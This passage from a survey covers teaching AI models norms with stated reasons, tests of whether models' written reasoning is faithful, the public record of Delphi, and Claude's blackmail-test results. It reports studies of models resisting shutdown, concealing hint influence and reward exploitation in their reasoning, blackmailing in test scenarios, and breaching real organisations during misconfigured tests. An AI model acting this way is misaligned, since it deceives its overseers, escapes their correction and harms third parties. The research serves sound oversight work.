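| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

The sentence about boxing worked best, but an irrelevant sentence produced more than half as much improvement. Other irrelevant sentences gave results between 21.5% and 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. The sentence about boxing is closer to a rule than a reason, since it doesn't explain why anyone would want a box.

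When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason for refusing, the share of harmless questions the model answered fell from 65% to 45%. In both experiments, attaching a fixed sentence to a behaviour seems to have spread that behaviour to new questions, whether or not the researchers wanted it to. If so, part of what looks like learning from reasons could be learning from a repeated phrase. This is less likely to explain Anthropic's results, because its advice covered varied situations in varied words.

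A written reason could also help in a simpler way, by making the model more likely to act consistently with it. Once the small model had written that it always boxes its answers, it tended to do so, and supplying that sentence at the start of its answer also made boxing more likely. In the blackmail scenario, a model trained on the advice data wrote out five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and complied with the shutdown. Training may have taught it to write the kind of text that blackmail would be unlikely to follow.

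de la Fuente and Conmy also tested richer behaviour. They trained models on advice in which concern for animals came with explicit reasons, and on versions that kept the practical recommendation but replaced those reasons with ordinary ones, such as convenience. The models trained on the explicit reasons showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts. This is closer to Anthropic's experiment, and here the content of the reasons did matter.

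The results also depend on which model writes the reasons. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers, the small model picked up the behaviour more strongly than when it rewrote them itself, but its score on a difficult science test also fell further. Anthropic may have avoided most of this drop because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote much of the data it learned from.

Examples still help when models are trained on stated reasons. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a fictional charter for dispatching ships, then on examples that demonstrated five of its seven rules. One model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. When the researchers replaced the documents' examples of those two rules with the same amount of description, the improvement shrank, both in that model and in a second one.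 Describing good behaviour differs slightly from giving reasons for it, but the result suggests that a model learns a principle better when it also sees someone apply it.

A small share of contrary examples can undo the training. In another of their experiments, a model followed the charter in 90% of cases when the later examples were consistent with both the charter and simply seeking profit. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit, the model followed the charter in only 13% of cases, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that principles and demonstrations worked best together.

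Reasons can strengthen bad behaviour too. De la Fuente and Conmy trained a model on answers that gave reasons to keep it running, such as the loss of unfinished work and of what it had learned about its users. The version with the most explicit reasons resisted shutdown most strongly in 36 new scenarios. In one, it was working at a university help desk during a change of accounts, and it kept recommending that the university leave it running when the user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident.

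## Tests of whether a stated reason is the real one

The shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings gave plausible reasons. Nisbett and Wilson knew the reasons were wrong only because they had laid out the stockings themselves. Tests of faithfulness in language models work similarly. Researchers control one possible cause of an answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

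### Changing a detail that should not matter

Suppose a restaurant has a language model assign tables and give a reason for each decision. A researcher submits 1,000 booking requests twice, the second time changing only the customer's address to one on a wealthy street. In 200 cases, the customer gets a window table only with the wealthy address. The model mentions the address in its reasons for 50 of those tables and gives a different reason, such as the size of the party, for the other 150.

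The address made a visible difference to 200 bookings, and the stated reason didn't mention it in 150 of them, so the rate of unmentioned influence is 75%. This rate leaves out the other 800 bookings, where the address made no visible difference. The same 150 are 15% of all 1,000 bookings, so readers need to know which rate a study reports.

Some of the 200 changes may also be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations when given the same input twice, and argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this. Suppose the researcher resubmits the original requests unchanged, and 40 customers get a window table only the second time. Then about 40 of the 200 changes probably had nothing to do with the address. If none of the reasons given for those 40 mentioned the address, the corrected rate is 110 ÷ 160,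 or about 69%.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on chain of thought (CoT), the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In one experiment, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed reasoning to support it.

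The researchers controlled the order of the options, so the result is good evidence that the order influenced the answers. But people and models can both easily follow a pattern in that order without noticing it. It would be more worrying if a model's explanation left out something obvious.

### Hints given to reasoning models

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more obvious influences in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave multiple-choice questions to two models trained to reason at length, and added hints such as a statement that the answer was C. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

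Lack of space is unlikely to explain the omissions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. Chen and colleagues also found that when models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Barez and colleagues cite a case from another study in which a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and wrote several steps of working that ended in 4. That study's researchers traced the model's internal processing and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 to make the calculation give 4. STaR similarly marks the right answer and has the model write a rationale that leads to it.

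Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the runs that included one, or about 29%. The table gives the lowest and highest rates from Young's study beside the earlier results.

| Model | Study | Hint acknowledged when it changed the answer |
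|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | about 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | about 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

A model's family and training method predicted these rates better than its size did. The rates also varied by type of hint, with models acknowledging 53.9% of the hints that invited them to agree with someone and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

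Small differences between models mean little, because the rate at which explanations acknowledge a hint depends on how they are judged. Three automated methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. That difference is too small to explain the gap between 40% and 90%.

Readers who see only a model's final answer may learn much less than those who see its reasoning. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are usually shorter, and that a keyword search also counts passing mentions of a hint.

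### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They asked models pairs of questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A.

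In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but the two are inconsistent. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

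The researchers tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points on questions of that type.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against this leaning.

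| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on Chen and colleagues' test and very well on Arcuschin and colleagues', but the two rates measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the many on which the model had no reason to go wrong. The 0.04% rate means the model rarely contradicted itself in this systematic way, but it doesn't show that the model's other explanations were faithful.

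The cause of the contradictions is also less certain, because the researchers had planted nothing to produce them. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the order of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and that those facts might honestly lead to different answers. They still think it more likely that the models often lean towards an answer first and justify it afterwards, because they found signs of the leaning in a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. The models also sometimes kept the same facts for one version of a question while changing them for the other.

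More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when it could write up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024. With the higher limit, it made up reasons to say yes or no to some questions it had declined to answer for lack of information under the lower one.

### Editing or removing the reasoning

Another way to test written reasoning is to change it and see whether the answer changes too. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model was asked what share of the population has at least four. It multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't an option,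 and chose 4.67%. The correct figure was still in the question, so the model had relied on its written steps.

They also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The last column below gives roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over all the cutoff points.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting it short |
|---|---|---|---|
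| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 84% | 7% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model changed its answer to more than 60% of the algebra problems when all the reasoning was removed, but to fewer than 10% of the easy science questions. Its answers to the science questions therefore rarely depended on the reasoning it wrote first.

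Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning in two other ways. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no better accuracy than leaving it out, so the model wasn't benefiting merely from extra time to compute. Rewording it left accuracy about the same, so the benefit didn't depend on the exact phrasing. Valmeekam and colleagues later got better scores with irrelevant reasoning, but they had trained their models on it.

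These edits test whether a model uses its reasoning, which is only part of faithfulness. If the booking model writes that a large party needs more space, and deleting that sentence changes which table it picks, then the sentence affected the choice, but the address might still have affected it more.

A low score can also reflect ability. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* points out that they tested only one family of models, and its title suggests that models may look less faithful because they are more accurate. A model that already knows the answer to an easy question will give it with or without the reasoning.

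Later work has applied such edits to individual steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a study in which corrupting a step no longer affected the answer after about 70% to 85% of the reasoning. The steps after that point may only have confirmed or restated a decision the model had already made.

### Incomplete reasons that still help

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A model's answer depends on so many calculations that any readable account has to leave most of them out.

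They ran hint tests on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. When they replaced those explanations with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so the models were using reasoning that the hint test had classed as unfaithful. They also found that a hint could affect the answer through the reasoning without being mentioned in it. The wealthy address might lead the booking model to write that the customer would enjoy a view, and that sentence might then lead it to choose the window table. The view would be a real reason for the choice, but a customer with an ordinary address who was refused the same table would mainly want to know that the address had influenced it.

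Zaman and Srivastava also had the models explain each answer many times. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The researchers take this as a sign that single explanations were merely incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time on every question would have about the same chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%), and most users read only one explanation. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a hidden label or visual mark.

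Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer stronger evidence that incomplete reasons can be useful. They tested whether an explanation helps predict what a model will do next. A second model saw the first model's answer to one question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted its answer about a slightly different patient. It did this with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

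gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, for example, the gain is 8 of a possible 30 percentage points, or about 27%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests models have some access to their own workings, which a separate explainer like the Frogger generator would lack.

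But 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the impartial-sounding principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, dropping the principle when following it would have killed the women.

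Mayne and colleagues found that, in predictions of income, explanations were about 40% more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education, but no more likely when they differed in race or sex. The researchers did not find that the models' explanations generally hid prejudice. The models may instead have trouble describing how they weigh the factors that matter most.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that an incomplete reason can help predict a model's behaviour on average. It gives much less support for relying on the explanation of any single decision.

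### Developers' measurements in 2026

Many researchers rely on a model's written reasoning without testing it. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning, and found that 217 treated it as an account of how the model worked and based their main claims on that. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so.

Developers test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones because they use its written reasoning to monitor it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argues that the reasoning only needs to contain enough information for developers to monitor the model in practice, not everything that affected an answer. METR's experiments suggested that it might contain enough.

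More recent reports are less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which one model reads another's reasoning and answers questions about it, such as whether a hint influenced the result. Under ordinary conditions, the reading model could infer less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer, but it remained in two groups of tests in which a planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave an "independent-looking rationale".

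Astra's final answers did cite the influence more often than Sol's on health questions involving a patient's opinion, although its reasoning revealed less. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the decline showed why it is important to have ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what three leading developers report. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but less of it in more powerful models. These results are hard to rank because the companies use different tests and largely evaluate their own models.

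Davies and Bearman also point out that no single test is enough. Hint tests are used to find reasons made up after the fact. Editing the text shows whether the model depends on it, and rewording it shows whether the wording carries information that an ordinary reader would miss. None of the three developers reports the full set of tests.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, the steps are more likely to matter to its answer. Lanham and colleagues' results on algebra and easy science support this. Astra's gap also narrowed when it wrote longer reasoning, which supports this too, although longer text also gives a reader more information.

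On the logic questions, cutting the reasoning short often changed the answer, even though the full reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point. A model can also work backwards from an answer on a difficult task, as the trigonometry problem shows.

This defence is weakest for common sense, because people and capable models can usually see that a customer should pay for dinner without working through several steps. Of the tasks Lanham and colleagues tested, HellaSwag was the closest to everyday knowledge, and written reasoning lowered accuracy on it by about five points. A model that explains a social judgement may well have been able to reach it without the explanation.

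### Sound reasons that were not the cause

A justification can be good even if it had no part in producing the answer. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined something like a remembered table of sums with a separate calculation. When asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation correctly shows that the answer is 95, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't describe the method the model used.

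Anyone can check such a justification without knowing anything about the model. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tests this kind of checking as a separate skill by measuring whether a model can find the first error in a written argument, regardless of whether the conclusion looks acceptable. In Cohen and colleagues' study, the people who corrected ChatGPT's mistakes on law school questions presumably used its explanations in the same way.

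The defence works when the question is whether a particular answer is right, but not when someone wants to know what the model will do next time. A thoughtful person could defend GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures, but the principle didn't predict the model's next decision. For a system meant to follow social norms, predicting what it will do is often more important, since its owner can't review every decision in advance.

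Training a model on good reasons doesn't guarantee that the reasons it states will be the real ones either. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 result in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Chen and colleagues had found that faithfulness rose modestly with similar training, then levelled off. The effect probably depends on the model and the test, but neither result suggests that rewarding correct answers is enough to make a model state its real reasons.

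### Causes that nobody thought to test

In all the hint tests, the researchers choose which influence to test. The tests can show that an explanation left out that influence, but an explanation that mentions it may still leave out others. The tests also usually detect an influence only when it changes the answer. If the wealthy address made the booking model more inclined to offer a window table to someone who would have got one anyway, the researchers would record no effect.

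Paired questions don't require planting a cause, but they only work where two answers would plainly contradict each other. Such contradictions are easy to arrange in questions about rivers or release dates but harder in questions about norms, because small differences between two situations can justify different treatment. Someone who excuses a friend for arriving late but not a colleague may be biased, or may know that the colleague kept ten people waiting.

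Most of the published rates also come from multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, while an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone asks it for a reason. A test can only reveal influences that its designer thought to check. The researcher who varied the customers' addresses could find that every explanation mentioned them and still miss that the model was giving the worst tables to people with foreign surnames.

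## What public use of norm-trained systems has shown

The public could also question Delphi, the model of moral judgement behind the game-playing agent GALAD. Anthropic's Claude models are a more recent case of public use, because the company sells versions trained with stories and stated reasons.

### How Delphi learned to judge

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) put Delphi online on 14 October 2021, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). Visitors typed in a situation and received a short verdict. To show why context matters, the accompanying paper, *Delphi* (2021), points out that helping a friend is generally good, but helping one spread fake news is not. AI2 (2021) counted millions of inputs in the first few weeks.

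In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training Delphi from a language model that had already learned to answer common-sense questions. They fine-tuned the model on 1.7 million short situations paired with judgements. About 1.5 million of these came from *Social Chemistry 101* and most of the rest from *Moral Stories*. *Social Chemistry 101* has far fewer than 1.5 million rules, so the researchers produced many examples by rewording. For instance, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement to agree with, and swapped "kind" for "rude" to make one to reject. The 1.7 million judgements therefore come from a much smaller number of opinions that people gave.

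On examples kept out of training, Delphi agreed with crowd workers 92.8% of the time. The figure was 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3, or 82.8% for GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on a thousandth of its data, compared with 93.2% when trained on all of it, so much of its ability probably came from the model it was built on.

The researchers also wrote 259 situations to test whether added context changed Delphi's verdict as it should. When context changed people's judgements, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and it matched the size of the change 74.5% of the time. For example, mowing the lawn late at night was rude, but acceptable for someone living in the middle of nowhere.

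### Verdicts that changed with the wording

Visitors soon found changes in the system's answers that made less sense. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, who study machine ethics, collected several in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. The system rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. It rated violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as immoral. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What* reports that it rated becoming a robot as "bad" but becoming a cyborg as "acceptable".

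Other failures were more serious. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Delphi answered "It's okay" to a white man walking towards you at night, but gave a racist answer when "white" was changed to "black". The site also had a tool that ranked two situations by acceptability, which gave bigoted results. AI2 later removed the tool.

Allen and Karlan explain each of these verdicts as a statistical blend of opinions about situations described in similar words. Crowd workers reasonably disapprove of violence, so the word "violently" counts against the cook even though nobody gets hurt. Approving words can presumably have the opposite effect. Jiang and colleagues list "mass genocide for greater good" among the queries Delphi got wrong.

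This was hard to predict from the high score on held-out examples, because those examples came from the same sources as the training data. Those sources included Reddit posts asking for advice, which would rarely have mentioned genocide and the greater good in the same sentence.

Jiang and colleagues later measured Delphi's bias more systematically. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or social class, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%.

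The drop suggests that many of the errors came from reading the statements as descriptions of how the world is, where poor people often can't exercise their rights. But the test covers only one kind of sentence, so a model could affirm every right of black people and still give a racist judgment about a black man out for a walk.

Delphi's judgments about manners abroad were also inconsistent. It correctly labelled a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

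### The case against a moral verdict machine

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), released three weeks after the launch, argued that training a morality model on crowd judgements was a mistake in principle. The peer-reviewed version is *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022).

Some objections to Delphi concern its data. It judged drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "It's bad", which is sound medical advice but has nothing to do with morality. It answered "you shouldn't" to both a pregnant woman and a Mormon who wanted coffee, although one case concerns health and the other religion. Much of the material came from Reddit. The workers who judged it were overwhelmingly white and American in the source datasets that recorded who they were.

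Better data could fix these problems, but Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral opinions at all. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight is often close to the true weight, but moral questions have no measurable answer for opinions to converge on. They point out that most people in parts of Europe hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model that learned the average view would learn the prejudice. They also argue that societies improve their morals through dissent. A model trained on average opinion in a slaveholding society would have labelled the abolitionists' views as wrong.

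Delphi's developers had described it as a model of what people think, not of what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that answers "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, whatever its developers intended. This is the is-ought problem again, and the wording of the answer matters. "Most of the American workers we asked would call this rude" reports an opinion that the reader is free to reject, while "It's rude" leaves out whose opinion it is.

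Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi can't be held accountable for its verdicts on new cases, and that the workers whose judgements trained it have no control over those verdicts. They therefore call such systems "unsafe at any accuracy". They would prefer machines with safety features, and note that a seat belt protects people without understanding ethics.

The objection is strongest against a machine that advises people or makes decisions about them. It is weaker against using a model like Delphi to stop a game-playing agent from stealing lamps, as Ammanabrolu and colleagues did. Their agent also needed some standard of bad behaviour, which a safety device like a seat belt can't provide.

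### How Delphi's developers responded

AI2 added a disclaimer within days and later required visitors to accept terms by ticking three boxes. An updated version no longer gave some of the silliest verdicts. Allen and Karlan report that the researchers wrote a blog post conceding mistakes and admitting surprise at how hard people had tried to expose Delphi's limitations. AI2 also changed how it reviews public demonstrations, according to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*.

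The developers then took 78,131 queries from the public site, most of them about race, gender or other social identities, and had at least three workers check Delphi's answer to each. They trained Delphi+ on the corrections, and it disagreed with 0.7% of the human-rights statements, about half the original rate.

Jiang and colleagues' 2025 paper also gives the project a different philosophical basis. The 2021 paper had dismissed applying ethical theories to complex situations as "arbitrary and simplistic", which annoyed Allen and Karlan, and Talat's group. The 2025 paper, which has a philosopher among its authors, draws on John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that people's moral principles could be found by collecting their judgements on many cases. He later added that principles of justice should correct those judgements where they are prejudiced.

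Delphi covers only the first half of that method, so the researchers built a hybrid to try out the second. Given "mass genocide for greater good", the hybrid works roughly as follows:

1. It splits the phrase into parts and adds paraphrases.
2. Delphi judges each one. "Mass genocide" comes out negative and "achieve a greater good" positive.
3. Hand-written rules, such as "do not kill", add their own judgements.
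4. A solver looks for the set of judgements with the fewest contradictions, and takes the final verdict from it.

Delphi alone had rated the phrase neutral, but the hybrid rates it negative. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally extreme queries from the public site and fell by 2.0% on ordinary examples. Users can also trace which judgement led to the hybrid's verdict, which partly answers the point about accountability. But the researchers had to choose the ten rules, and they had previously said that one advantage of learning from a crowd was that they made fewer such choices themselves.

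Jiang and colleagues now state that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday ethical decisions. They have accepted much of the criticism of Delphi, but they still think that predicting people's judgements is worthwhile.

The two sides found some common ground. In a joint talk, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality*, Jiang and Talat (2023) presented later work that tries to avoid averaging people's judgments. If one person thinks it is bad to lie to protect a friend's feelings and another thinks it is good, the average is neutral, the same as for wearing a blue shirt, which nobody minds. A newer system, Kaleido, instead lists the considerations on each side. For the lie, it lists honesty against and the friend's well-being in favour, and the reader has to weigh them.

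### Released Claude models and the blackmail test

Kutasov and colleagues state that Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, including the stories and the reasoned advice, to try to teach every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 how to behave. They report that Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests that include the blackmail scenario. The Next Web gives the rate for Claude Opus 4 as 96%, with several other companies' models at about 80% or more, and reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero.

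The zeros do not all have the same explanation, because Anthropic trained two of the models on scenarios much like the test.

| Model | Trained on scenarios like the test | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0% |

Sonnet 4.5 gives a reason to be cautious about such scores. Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in situations unlike its training, far more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models did. This fits their view that training a model for a test corrects its behaviour in that test and little else. The comparison is weaker evidence that stories and reasons made the difference, because Anthropic also changed its other training data, reinforcement learning tasks and rewards between these models.

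Later models may also have an advantage on the blackmail test because, unlike the models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, they may have read about the scenario in pretraining. A model that has read dozens of articles about Kyle Johnson's affair may recognise the email inbox as a test.

Kutasov and colleagues describe the zeros as results on their current tests, not as a guarantee of safety, and they acknowledge that their audits can't rule out catastrophic actions by Opus 4.5 in some untested situation. They ran most of their experiments on smaller models and have no systematic evidence about how well the methods work as models grow.

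Ordinary use can't confirm the improvement either, because The Next Web reports that Anthropic has never seen the blackmail behaviour in deployment, even with its older models.

Later Claude models have acted without authorisation in other ways. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

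Opus 4.7 is a later production model than Opus 4.5, so it should have had the training. Kutasov and colleagues' statement predates the release of Mythos 5 and doesn't cover internal models. The breaches show that a model can score zero for blackmail and still commit serious misconduct elsewhere. It's unclear from the breaches whether the stories and reasons helped, because nobody ran the same tests on versions of these models trained without them. The models were also taking part in hacking exercises, so they may have misjudged which targets were permitted, which is a different failure from choosing to blackmail someone.

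### Unplanned questions and missing comparisons

Within days, the public had tested Delphi for free on cases that researchers would probably never have tried, such as violent potato-mashing and a $15 million Christmas. These queries became the training data for Delphi+. The breaches by Claude models were also unplanned and happened because someone had set up the tests wrongly.

The failures that become public give little idea of how often a system fails. If visitors sent Delphi 3 million queries and 1% of the verdicts were offensive, there would be 30,000 offensive verdicts, far more than any journalist could print. At 0.1%, there would still be 3,000, and the news coverage would look much the same. A random sample of queries would distinguish the two cases, though it would overstate the failure rate in ordinary use if many visitors were trying to provoke failures.

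To measure what the moral training contributed, AI2 could have given a randomly chosen half of its visitors the underlying model without that training, and had people rate a sample of verdicts from each model. Even an accurate failure rate for the trained model alone would not show how much the training had changed its verdicts.

A similar trial with Claude would be harder to justify, because some customers would get a model that its developer believed to be less safe. It might also be inconclusive. Suppose the stories halved the rate of serious misconduct, from one in a million tasks to one in two million. With 10 million tasks in each group, there would be about ten incidents without the stories and five with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
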